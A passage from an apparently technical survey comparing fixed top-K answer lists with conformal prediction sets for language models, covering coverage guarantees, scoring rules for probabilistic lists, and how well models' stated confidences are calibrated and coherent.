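Varying the size of the sets may not help even when questions differ greatly in difficulty. In the table, the top answer is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, but with an average of one answer per question, it is still best to give every question one answer. Dropping the answer to a hard question would lose a 0.30 chance of including the correct answer, and the best replacement, a second answer to another hard question, would add only a 0.25 chance.

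Lorieul and colleagues prove that, in general, a top-K list does as well as sets of varying size exactly when the K-th most likely answer to every question is at least as probable as the (K+1)-th answer to any other question. The artificial case doesn't meet this condition at K = 2. The second answer to an easy question has a probability of 0.05, while the third answer to a hard one has 0.20, so moving a place from easy questions to hard ones includes the correct answer more often.

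They illustrate the two situations with six labels. If every image has two possible labels that are about equally likely, a top-2 list always includes the right one, and varying the list's length would not improve it. Now suppose a third of the images have one possible label, a third have two equally likely labels and a third have three. A top-2 list then misses a third of the time on the last group, or 1/9 of the time overall. Sets of one, two and three labels for the respective groups also average two labels per image, but never miss.

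Real photographs resemble the second situation. Lorieul and colleagues used an existing image classifier to compare top-5 lists on ImageNet with sets that averaged five labels. The variable-size sets missed the correct label 37% less often. Three quarters of them had fewer than five labels, but one in twenty had more than 20, and the largest had 78. Misses fell by about 41% on photographs of butterflies and moths, with an average of three labels, and by about 16% on plants and on fungi.

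A more controlled test replaced each handwritten digit's label with a random one from the same group of digits. When all groups had the same size, variable-size sets were hardly better than fixed-size lists. When the groups differed in size, sets averaging three labels always included the correct label, while top-3 lists left it out about 10% of the time.

Lorieul and colleagues kept the average set size at exactly K by choosing the cutoff from the model's probabilities on the test images. This procedure needs no labels, but it doesn't control coverage, which a user can measure only by checking the sets against the labels.

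### Comparing probabilities across questions

A top-K list needs only the right order of answers within each question, but a single probability cutoff for all questions also needs probabilities that are comparable between questions. Suppose a model orders all the answers correctly but is underconfident on easy questions, where it gives the first three answers 0.60, 0.20 and 0.15, and very overconfident on hard ones, where it gives the first answer 0.95. A cutoff of 0.10 returns three answers to easy questions and one to hard ones, for an average of two. Coverage is then 98% on easy questions and 30% on hard ones, or 64% overall, compared with 75% for a top-2 list.

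Conformal calibration would still reach a 90% target with this model, but the threshold might have to be so loose that the sets lose their advantage over the fixed list. If the model assigns 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005 to the other answers to a hard question, and 0.05 to the fourth answer to an easy one, the cutoff falls to 0.01. The system then returns four answers to every question, as the fixed list does.

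Lorieul and colleagues expected estimation errors of this sort to favour top-K lists when training data was scarce. That never happened in their experiments. On a collection of clothing images, the variable sets did better even with 195 training images, and their advantage was larger than with 50,000. Overconfidence did little harm either. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels, correcting an overconfident model's probabilities reduced the average miss rate of variable sets only from 0.88% to 0.87%. The rate for top-K lists was 1.28% both before and after, since the correction cannot change the order of the labels for any image. (These rates are averages over all values of K.)

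Top-K lists and variable-size sets can use the same training. Lorieul and colleagues prove that cross-entropy, which is consistent for top-K lists, also leads to the best variable-size sets, and that the Brier score works for both. A loss that only trains the model to rank answers correctly would be enough for top-K lists but not for sets chosen by a common cutoff.

Language models' probabilities may not be as comparable across questions as those of the image classifiers. The image classifiers were trained with cross-entropy, whereas later training for single correct answers pushes a language model's q towards 1 for the top answer on both easy and hard questions. This removes the difference in q between easy and hard questions that a common cutoff relies on.

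### What each design gives up

Conformal prediction needs calibration questions with known answers, and for medical questions this may mean paying experts to label them. The hospital can reuse the same questions to compute a new threshold after a model update, provided the new model was not trained on them. If its patient population changes, the hospital needs new labelled cases or reliable weights for the old ones.

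The user must also tolerate sets of awkward sizes. A doctor who reads only the first three answers of each set loses some of the coverage. In the artificial case, sets of one and four cover 90% of questions, but cutting the sets of four down to three lowers this to 82.5%. A very accurate model can also produce empty sets. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 97% of questions and the target is 90%. If coverage with the one-minus-probability score is exactly 90%, the threshold must exclude a correct top answer on at least 7% of questions. Those sets are empty, because a threshold that excludes the top answer excludes all the others too. Cortes and colleagues return the top answer in such cases, which can only raise coverage.

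A top-K list always fits the screen, but it has more places than easy questions need and too few for some hard ones. With K = 3, the second or third answer is correct for only 8% of easy questions, while the list omits the correct answer for a quarter of hard questions. Every list has the same length, so a doctor cannot use the length to tell whether a question is easy or hard.

A list's hit rate also depends on the mix of questions. If the share of hard questions rises from half to nine tenths, the hit rate of a top-3 list falls from 86.5% to 77.3%, but the user can't tell, because every list still has three answers. With sets of one answer for easy questions and four for hard ones, coverage stays at 90% in this case and the average size grows from 2.5 to 3.7. The user can then see that the questions have become harder without knowing any of the correct answers. This works only if the model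 gives its top answers lower probabilities on hard questions, so it would not help with the overconfident model above.

### A fixed list with a guaranteed rate

Puri and colleagues contrast their method with conformal prediction, saying that their models learn to give the K most likely answers without guaranteeing how much of the probability those answers cover. This is accurate for their method, but fixed-length lists can have a coverage guarantee, because the conformal proof works for any nonconformity score, including an answer's rank in the model's own ordering.

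Suppose the correct answer ranks first on 60 of 99 calibration questions, second on 15, third on 11, fourth on 9 and fifth on 4. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th lowest of these ranks, which is 4. The system then returns the top four answers to every new question. This list is a conformal prediction set, so the usual guarantee of 90% coverage applies.

The ranks in this example roughly match the artificial case, where four answers cover 95% of questions. Coverage exceeds 90% because ranks take only a few values, which produces ties. As with any conformal threshold, the result depends on which questions happen to be in the calibration set. About one in eight calibration sets of 99 questions would give K = 3, with 86.5% coverage.

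So the advantage of variable sets is that they are shorter on average. A user who prefers lists of equal length can still have a guarantee, but the lists will be longer. As a compromise, a user who can tell kinds of question apart beforehand can calibrate a separate K for each. With an 85% target and many calibration questions, a single K would be 3, with 86.5% coverage. Separate values would be K = 1 for easy questions and K = 4 for hard ones, which covers 90% with an average of 2.5 answers.

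Sometimes the space on the screen determines K, so the user cannot adjust it to reach a target coverage but can still measure the coverage. If a list of three contains the correct answer to 865 of 1,000 fresh questions, coverage is about 86.5%, and the user can say with 95% confidence that it is at least about 84.6%. As with conformal prediction, this requires labelled questions from the same source as the new ones. The user can choose either K or the coverage, and the other then depends on the model.

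### Calibrating a learned list

If a language model has learned to write lists of K answers with stated confidences, a conformal method can use the list as its candidate pool and one minus the stated confidence as the nonconformity score. If the correct answer to a calibration question is not on the list, its score is infinite. The user computes the threshold as usual and keeps the answers whose scores are at or below it.

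This works well when the list's hit rate is above the target. Suppose a model always lists the four most likely answers to the artificial questions and gives the exact p for each. The full lists have a hit rate of 95%. With an 85% target and a large calibration set, the confidence cutoff is 0.15, which leaves one answer on easy questions and four on hard ones. Calibration cuts the average list from 4 answers to 2.5 and lowers coverage from 95% to 90%, still above the target.

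The guarantee holds even if the confidences are wrong, because the threshold is set by comparing them with known answers. Their quality affects only how many answers the system can remove. In one example from Puri and colleagues, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. A cutoff of 0.35 keeps only tuberculosis and a cutoff of 0.30 keeps all three, so no cutoff can separate pneumonia from bronchitis.

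No cutoff can add an answer that the model did not list. On the modified HotPotQA, the trained lists of three had a hit rate of about 0.27, and Puri and colleagues report pass@K below 30% on that dataset.

Suppose, then, that a list of three has a hit rate of 0.27 and the user has 999 calibration questions. The correct answer comes first on 190 of them, second on 50 and third on 30, and is missing on the remaining 729. With an answer's position as its score, the user gets these results:

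| Target coverage | Rank of the threshold | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 190 | 1 |
| 24% | 240 | 2 |
| 27% | 270 | 3 |
| 28% | 280 | No threshold works |

A better score can't change the last row, because only 270 of the calibration questions have a finite score. The lowest miscoverage level that any threshold can meet is therefore 73%, so a selection from these lists can guarantee at most about 27% coverage. Good confidences could still reduce the number of answers needed for a coverage target such as 24%, by removing answers from lists that probably contain no correct answer.

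The "everything else" label of Noorani and colleagues would allow a 90% coverage target, but at least 63% of questions would need the label, because sets without it contain the correct answer on at most 27% of all questions. The share would be as low as 63% only if the system never put the label on a question whose list already contains the correct answer.

A user who needs more than 27% has to enlarge the pool, either by training the model with a larger K or by having it write several lists for each question. The user then has to calibrate again with the new pools, whose hit rate becomes the new ceiling. Even a long list may not raise the ceiling much when the questions leave out information needed to answer them, as many do in the modified HotPotQA.

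### Charging for each answer

Instead of fixing the size or the coverage, a developer can train a system to balance them. Cortes and colleagues use the loss

1[correct answer not in the set] + λ · cost(size of the set),

where the first term is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the number of answers or its logarithm. They first train a classifier to rank the labels. A second, small neural network then looks at each image and chooses whether to return the top 1, 2, 4 or 8 labels. Because neither the miss nor the choice of size changes smoothly, the second network trains on a smoother substitute, and they prove that minimising the substitute also minimises the original loss.

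With a penalty of λ = 0.12 per answer, the top answer to a hard artificial question scores 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18, the top two score 0.55 − 0.24 = 0.31 and the top four score 0.90 − 0.48 = 0.42, so the system should return four. For an easy question, one answer scores 0.78 and two score only 0.71, so it should return one. These are the same set sizes as before.

On three image collections, the trained system matched the 98% accuracy of top-K lists while using about half as many labels. On ImageNet, it matched their 95% accuracy with about two thirds as many. The results were almost the same whether the penalty was the number of labels or its logarithm.

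Cortes and colleagues also say that an earlier method by Denis and Hebiri (2017), which maximises accuracy under a limit on set size, does no better than top-K lists in their setting because it always returns as many answers as the limit allows. This is true if the limit applies to every set, but not if it applies to the average size, which is how Lorieul and colleagues describe the method. In the artificial case, sets with an average of two answers give 82.5% coverage, compared with 75% for the top-2 list.

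The comparison with conformal prediction is closer. Cortes and colleagues trained their system on artificial data with ten classes to choose a probability cutoff for each input. With 50,000 training examples it did only slightly better than conformal prediction, and with 500,000 it did clearly better. It also did better on the four image collections when the classifier was weak. If a model's probabilities equal p, no system can beat a common cutoff on average size, so the extra training probably helps by correcting errors in the probabilities. A weak classifier makes more of these errors, which would explain why less data was enough in that case.

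The user cannot tell from the penalty λ what coverage to expect, and the best λ for a 90% target depends on the data. A developer could train the system at several values of λ and use Learn Then Test, the calibration method from the section on free-form answers, to find one that meets the target on fresh questions.

The score that Wang and colleagues designed to favour sets of one builds calibration into a similar trade-off. For each question, they consider the set that minimises

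1[more than one answer] + λ · (number of answers) − η · (total probability of the answers).

The weight given to coverage is η. As η rises, the best set can only grow, so each answer's nonconformity score is the lowest η at which it enters the set. Split conformal prediction then uses the calibration data to set a single η for all questions, and the coverage guarantee applies. The penalty for including more than one answer affects which sets grow first, and the target coverage determines how far they grow.

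### Pruning the options and asking again

A conformal set can also be a step towards a single answer. In *Prune 'n Predict*, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that language models do better on multiple-choice questions with fewer wrong options. They gave three models questions with 15 options, and accuracy rose almost steadily as they removed wrong options at random.

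Someone answering a real question doesn't know which options are wrong, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use a conformal set to decide which to remove. The system computes a set with, say, 95% coverage from the model's probabilities for the options. It then asks the model the question again with only the options in the set, relabelled from A. If the set is empty, contains one option or contains all of them, the system keeps the model's original answer. The method improved accuracy over asking once on questions about general knowledge and common misconceptions, and on tasks that require choosing the right software tool.

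When pruning removes the correct option, the second attempt cannot succeed. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the system then prunes the options at 95% coverage and reruns every question. Accuracy improves only if the model correctly answers more than 0.60/0.95, or 63.2%, of the questions where the correct option remains. At 90% coverage, it would need more than 66.7%. A lower coverage target removes more wrong options but also more correct ones, so the best target depends on how much the wrong options reduce the model's accuracy.

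An ideal model would gain nothing from the second attempt, because its most likely answer among all the options would still be the most likely after pruning. The improvement therefore shows that the models do not fully use their knowledge when there are many options. A second model can also do the pruning and add knowledge that the first one lacks. Vishwakarma and colleagues note that when there are many options, a measure of text similarity can prune them with little compute and no call to a language model.

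The system could also prune several times, but each round adds to the risk of losing the correct option. Two rounds at 95% coverage could together remove it on up to 10% of questions, so keeping it on 95% of questions would require about 97.5% coverage in each round. The final output is a single answer, and the coverage guarantee for the set does not apply to it.

### Training with conformal quantities

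Because smaller sets leave fewer options for the second attempt, Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a score to make the sets as small as possible at a given coverage. At 95% coverage, this score gave smaller sets on average than the model's own probabilities did, and accuracy improved more when the model answered again. Training requires a threshold to calculate the set sizes, but that threshold is not guaranteed to give the same coverage on new questions.

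As explained in the section on conformal prediction, a model tends to fit its training questions better than new ones, so a threshold computed on the training questions is too strict. In an extreme case, a model has memorised those questions and gives every correct answer a probability of at least 0.99. The threshold is then at least 0.99, so the system returns at most one answer to a new question. If the model's top answer is right on 60% of new questions, coverage is at most 60%, whatever the target was.

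Choosing between scores has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good scores on the same 99 calibration questions and picks the one with the smallest sets. That will usually be the score whose threshold happened to be strictest. If the 20 thresholds varied independently, the chosen score would average about 84% coverage, although each score had an expected coverage of 90% before the choice.

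The remedy is to finish all training and selection first, then compute the threshold on questions used for neither. Vishwakarma and colleagues, for example, fix the score before they run split conformal prediction. When the training set is large, calibration needs only a small share of it. Puri and colleagues trained on 25,000 cases from DDXPlus, and setting aside 1,000 of them for calibration would have used 4%.

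The same caution applies to the miscoverage level. In *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to choose two levels, one for deciding when to give a single answer and one for deciding when to give none. They computed the training reward from results on a test set, so those results cannot also show how well the chosen levels would work on new questions. They report that the method meets its 90% coverage target, but they also count as covered some questions that the system declines to answer, so the returned sets may contain the correct answer less than 90% of the time.

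If training has to reuse its own data, one can at least account for the harm this causes. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models*, do this for a different part of reinforcement learning. Each update changes how likely the model is to repeat its recent responses, and training algorithms usually ignore changes outside a fixed band to keep updates from becoming too large. Yang and colleagues instead set the ends of the band from the sizes of recent changes, so that a share of about α of new changes will fall outside it.

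With exchangeable data, a conformal argument would bound this share by about α. Here the training reuses responses and the model keeps changing, so they prove the weaker bound

share outside the band ≤ α + 2ε + 2D.

The term ε measures how far the stored changes differ from the distribution they came from, and D measures how far that distribution has since moved. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and D = 0.03, the bound is 0.20, twice the intended share. Storing more data does not by itself make ε small, because many of the stored values come from the same few responses.

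In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method improved single-answer accuracy on difficult mathematics problems compared with the same training under a fixed band. The bound limits how often an update falls outside the band, but it does not give the rate at which the trained model's answers are correct. A user who wants such a rate for a set or list would still have to calibrate the finished model on fresh questions.

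## When a list of answers with confidences is a probability distribution

A conformal set comes with one number, its target coverage, which is an average over many questions. Suppose a system with a 90% target returns appendicitis, a kidney stone and an ovarian cyst. The doctor does not learn which of the three is most likely, and cannot conclude that each has a probability of 30%.

The scores behind the set do not give these probabilities either. They give each answer a conformal p-value, which is the highest miscoverage level α at which the set still includes that answer. The overconfident model from the section on conformal prediction always had four candidate answers, which were correct 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the time. With a large calibration set, their p-values are about 1.00, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Exactly one of the four answers is correct, so their probabilities must sum to 1, but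 these p-values sum to about 1.60.

A learned list with a stated confidence beside each answer seems to fill this gap. Puri and colleagues write that one can interpret such a list as a distribution over plausible answers. On a single-answer question, this interpretation needs four conditions:

1. The listed answers exclude one another, so at most one can be correct.
2. The confidences sum to at most one.
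3. Whatever is left over is the probability that the correct answer is not on the list.
4. Each confidence means the probability that its answer is correct.

If a list assigns 0.5 to appendicitis and 0.3 to a kidney stone and meets all four conditions, it is a probability distribution over three outcomes: appendicitis, a kidney stone, and something else, with probability 0.2. The distribution does not specify how the 0.2 is divided among the other illnesses.

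If the answers exclude one another, the confidences are true probabilities, and the question has a correct answer, then the conditions on the sum and the remainder follow. Checking the sum is still useful because a user can do it without knowing the correct answer. Puri and colleagues withhold the reward for correct formatting when the confidences on a single-answer question sum to more than one. Their rule against duplicates does not ensure that the answers exclude one another.

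### How each condition can fail

"Pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" are not mutually exclusive, because every patient with bacterial pneumonia also has pneumonia. If a list gives them confidences of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance that it contains a correct answer is 0.5, not 0.9. A limit of 1 on the sum can penalise accurate confidences, since 0.7 and 0.5 could both be right for these two answers. Replacing "pneumonia" with "any other pneumonia" would make the answers mutually exclusive.

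Whether answers exclude one another also depends on the grader. If it accepts synonyms, "kidney stone" and "nephrolithiasis" are correct for the same patients, so if each has a confidence of 0.3, together they cover 0.3 of the probability, not 0.6. If it requires an exact match to one name, only one of them can be correct, so their confidences can be added. Those confidences then depend partly on which name the answer key uses.

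Models can also get the sum wrong. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) gives an example of two answers whose confidences total 110%. Dividing each confidence by the total makes them sum to one but doesn't show which was too high. If the confidences are 0.7 and 0.4, division gives 0.64 and 0.36, although the right values may be 0.7 and 0.3. Division also leaves no probability for unlisted answers.

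The remainder can be wrong even when the confidences sum to one. Suppose a model gives appendicitis 0.75 and a kidney stone 0.25, as the chances if the patient has one of the two. If only 80% of similar patients have either illness, the actual probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, and the remainder should be 0.20 instead of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore tell the model to include "None of the above" on open-ended questions and to make all the confidences sum to one. When they removed that entry from the prompt, the confidences matched outcomes less well. The remainder must also include the possibility that a question has no correct answer, such as one asking for the year in which Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo.

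Finally, the confidences may not be probabilities that the answers are correct. A model might give a rare illness 0.6 and a common one 0.3 because they cause the patient's symptoms in 60% and 30% of cases. If the common illness is ten times as frequent, then for every patient with these symptoms and the rare illness, there are five with the common one, so the rare illness should get only about 17% of the probability shared by the two. The list passes the check on the sum but ranks the illnesses in the wrong order.

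### Probabilistic top lists

*From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023) formally defines a probabilistic top-K list for a question with m possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The list contains K of these answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidences sum to at most 1, or to exactly 1 if the list contains all m answers.

A list is calibrated if each confidence equals p for its answer. It is true if it is calibrated and contains the K most likely answers. It is valid if it would be true for at least one possible set of probabilities. A list is valid only if the remainder divided by the number of unlisted answers, m − K, is no higher than the smallest listed confidence. Otherwise, at least one unlisted answer must be more likely than a listed one.

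Resin's example has four answers with p = (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) and lists of two:

| Answers listed | Confidences | Calibrated | Valid | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5, 0.1 | Yes | No | No |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5, 0.2 | No | Yes | No |

In the third row, both confidences are right, but the two unlisted answers share the remaining 0.4, which averages 0.2 each and is more than the 0.1 for answer 4. In the last row, the list would be true if p were (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2), but answer 4 has a probability of 0.1.

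A list can be calibrated and valid without containing the most likely answers. The five answers to the hard artificial question from the first section have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. A list of the first and third answers, with confidences of 0.30 and 0.20, is calibrated. It is also valid, because the remaining 0.50 is spread over three answers, an average of 0.167 each, which is below 0.20. But the list omits the second most likely answer, and a user who sees only the list can't tell.

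Calibration in Resin's sense is stricter than usual calibration, which averages over questions. In the artificial case, a model that always gives the top answer a confidence of 0.6 is calibrated in the usual sense, because that answer is right 60% of the time overall. But none of its lists is calibrated in Resin's sense, because p for the top answer is either 0.9 or 0.3.

### Scoring a list that leaves answers out

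A proper scoring rule for full distributions needs a probability for every possible answer. Resin fills the gap by dividing the remainder equally among the unlisted answers, which is called padding. If t(z) is the resulting probability of answer z and y is the correct answer, the Brier score over all m answers is

1 − 2t(y) + Σ t(z)²,

where lower is better. For the same p as before, the average scores are:

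| Report | Probabilities after padding | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, treated as certain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 |
| Answer 1 with 0.5 | 0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Answers 1 and 2 with 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.665 |
| Answers 1 and 4 with 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5, 0.15, 0.15, 0.2 | 0.675 |
| All four with their true probabilities | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.660 |

Among valid lists of a given length, a true list has the best average score, but an invalid list could score better. For example, padding a list that gives answer 1 a confidence of 0.5 and answer 4 a confidence of 0.1 produces exactly p. It scores 0.660, although it omits two answers more likely than answer 4. Resin therefore repeatedly removes the answer with the lowest confidence until the list is valid, then scores what remains and adds a small penalty. Here only answer 1 remains, so the score is 0.667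 plus the penalty, which is worse than the 0.665 for a true list of two.

Making a true list longer never worsens its average score, but adding answers helps little once the list covers most of the probability. If the remainder is smaller than every listed confidence, the list's average Brier score exceeds the full distribution's by a fraction smaller than the remainder. The logarithmic score, −log t(y), has no such limit. In an example with five answers, where the first has probability 0.99 and the second 0.01, listing only the first with its correct confidence raises the average Brier score by 0.4% and the average logarithmic score by 25%.

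Open-ended questions have no natural value of m. As m grows, the padded probability of each unlisted answer approaches zero, and the Brier score approaches

1 + Σ cᵢ² − 2c(y),

where the sum covers the listed answers and c(y) is zero if the correct answer is not listed. Its average is

1 + Σ (cᵢ − pᵢ)² − Σ pᵢ².

The average is lowest when each confidence equals p and the list contains the K most likely answers, so this score doesn't require knowing the number of possible answers. But when that number is unlimited, the validity check no longer helps, because the remainder divided by it is zero and every list passes.

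*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses the one-guess version of this score for forecasting questions, reversed so that higher is better. A guess with confidence c scores 2c − c² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. The paper leaves scoring several guesses to future work, and the formula above is one way to do it. On single-answer questions, that formula is equivalent to Puri and colleagues' reward with the Brier penalties summed over the list instead of averaged.

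The logarithmic score doesn't work when the possible answers are unlimited, because it becomes infinite whenever the correct answer is missing from the list. Treating "something else" as a single outcome would keep the score finite but would reward useless lists. A model could list three absurd diagnoses with confidence 0, give "something else" a probability of 1 and get a perfect score. The same list would also get a perfect Brier score if "something else" were a single outcome.

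Resin also considers the shortest list that holds at least a chosen share of p, such as 90%, which would be a variable-size set with probabilities attached. The padded scores do not reward this list correctly, and Resin leaves open whether any score can.

### Several correct answers

On a multi-answer question, each confidence is a separate yes-or-no probability, so the confidences need not sum to one. Puri and colleagues say that the list then corresponds to a multivariate Bernoulli distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of right and wrong answers. Three answers have eight combinations. Their probabilities sum to one, so seven numbers determine the distribution, but the list provides only three. In general, K answers require 2ᴷ − 1 numbers, as *Dependencies in Multiplex Networks* (2026) notes. The missing numbers describe how often answers are correct together.

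To measure the calibration of a whole list, Puri and colleagues need the probability that at least one answer is correct. On single-answer questions they add the confidences, which is right if the answers exclude one another. On multi-answer questions they use

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − c_K),

which is right if the answers are independent. For the 61-year-old man who coughs up blood, the model trained to state confidences gave pulmonary embolism 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. The formula gives 1 − 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.714. But the same three confidences are compatible with very different values:

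| How the answers depend on one another | At least one correct | All three correct | Average number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is correct only when embolism is, and tuberculosis only when both are | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.714 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Never correct together | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The chance of at least one correct answer is at least 0.45, the highest confidence, and at most 1.00, the sum of the confidences. The average number of correct answers depends only on that sum, so it is the same in every case.

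Assuming independence can lead to choosing the wrong list. In the earlier example, a blood count and a urinalysis were both appropriate for the same 60% of patients, and an ultrasound was appropriate for the other 40%. With confidences of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.84 for the blood count and urinalysis, where the true value is 0.60, and 0.76 for the blood count and ultrasound, where the true value is 1.00.

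The formula overestimates the probability that at least one answer is correct when similar answers tend to be right or wrong together. If a model writes three versions of one program and each works with probability 0.5, the formula gives 0.875, although the true probability that at least one works may be close to 0.5. A test of the whole list's calibration would then find a large error even though every individual confidence is correct.

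One remedy is to treat each combination of correct answers as a single answer, as Resin does for images with several labels. The list would give "blood count and urinalysis, but not ultrasound" 0.6 and "ultrasound only" 0.4. These entries exclude one another, so their probabilities sum to one and the padded scores apply. But ten tests have 1,024 combinations. If the user only wants to know whether at least one answer is correct, it is simpler to ask the model for that probability and check it against known answers.

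### Belief, sampling and population

Even when a list meets the conditions on the sum and the remainder, its numbers can describe different things:

| What the numbers describe | Meaning of 0.6 for appendicitis | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the correct answer | This answer is correct with probability 0.6 | Count how often answers given 0.6 are correct |
| The model's own sampling, q | The model gives this answer in 60% of samples | Ask the model the same question many times |
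| Frequencies in a population | 60% of a group of doctors would give this answer | Ask the doctors |

In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) found that researchers sometimes use a model's predicted distribution to represent the model's confidence and sometimes use it to represent disagreement among people. They ask whether equal probabilities for every answer mean that all the answers are plausible or that the prediction should not be trusted. They recommend using the distribution to represent human disagreement and a separate tool, such as a model trained to predict errors, to represent confidence.

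Belief and population frequencies can be very different. If 60% of people in a survey think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, Sydney should get 0.6 in a forecast of the survey's answers and close to 0 in a list of possible correct answers. The two are the same when the population is all patients with the same record and the frequencies are of their actual illnesses, because the probability of an illness given that record is its frequency among those patients.

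A model can also describe a distribution accurately but fail to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 for sampled answers and 0.03 for stated distributions.

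They found a similar difference on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The distance from the survey results was 0.22 when GPT-4o stated how the public would answer and 0.46 when it answered as 100 simulated people. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that more advanced models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, also fail to sample from given distributions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise found stated distributions of human behaviour more accurate in most cases, with exceptions among models built to simulate people.

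Training can bring a model's sampling closer to the distributions it states. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for outcomes it sampled too rarely and penalised it for outcomes it sampled too often. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. This training makes stated distributions describe q more reliably, but it does not make the stated distributions or q match p.

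Turning q into a belief about the correct answer requires comparing it with known cases. In an example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model gives phrases meaning that a case is urgent a combined probability of 0.60, but comparison with known cases might show that the probability of an urgent case is 0.51. Rescaling q over a fixed list does not replace this comparison. If two answers have q of 0.03 and 0.01, rescaling turns them into 0.75 and 0.25, although the model would almost always give some other answer.

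### Coherence and calibration

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of the listed answers is correct, their probabilities must sum to one. Coherent probabilities can still be miscalibrated. If a model gives every patient a 0.9 probability of appendicitis and 0.1 of a kidney stone, its probabilities are coherent, but if 60% of the patients have appendicitis and 40% have a kidney stone, it is far too confident in appendicitis.

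Calibrated confidences can also be incoherent. Suppose a model judges the two possible answers to each of 100 questions:

| Questions | Confidences | Correct answers given 0.7 | Correct answers given 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 25 | – |
| 50 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 45 | 5 |
| 25 | 0.3 and 0.3 | – | 25 |

The model assigns a confidence of 0.7 to 100 answers, of which 70 are correct, and 0.3 to another 100, of which 30 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences do not sum to one on half of the questions.

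Calibrated confidences must still sum to one on average when they cover all possible answers and exactly one is correct. If the average sum is not one, the confidences are miscalibrated, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answers. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, about each of three labels separately. Exactly one label applied, but Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, so they were too high overall. The sum does not show which labels' probabilities were too high.

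*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that under a proper scoring rule, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent one scores better whatever happens. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, gives the conditions under which this holds. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "the claim is true" and 0.6 to "the claim is false". The two Brier scores sum to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Lowering both probabilities by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces these totals to 0.405 and 0.605. The new forecast scores better in both cases, but it is still a bad forecast if the claim is almost certainly false.

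*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven recent models for a more demanding kind of coherence. A model might estimate that a news source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the source's claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. When the model is asked directly for the probability that the claim is true, its answer should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The models nearly always passed simple checks, such as whether their probabilities summed to one, but several failed this test.

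The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average from the values calculated from their separate estimates. Their errors against the exact probabilities were larger, equivalent to roughly nine points for probabilities near 50%. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, partly because at least one of two conflicting estimates must be wrong, but the inconsistency does not show which one. When the two estimates differed widely, Gemini 3.8 Flash made larger errors in its direct answers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 made larger errors in its calculated values.

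## How well language models' stated confidences meet those conditions

Anyone with enough questions whose answers are known can check whether a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and, in each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.95 for 60 answers, and 51 of them are correct (85%). It states a confidence of 0.55 for another 40, and 20 of them are correct (50%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

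A model can have a calibration error of zero without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In this example, it could give every answer a confidence of 0.71, since 71 of the 100 are correct. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, which is better for a model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some add AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 if the confidences are random.

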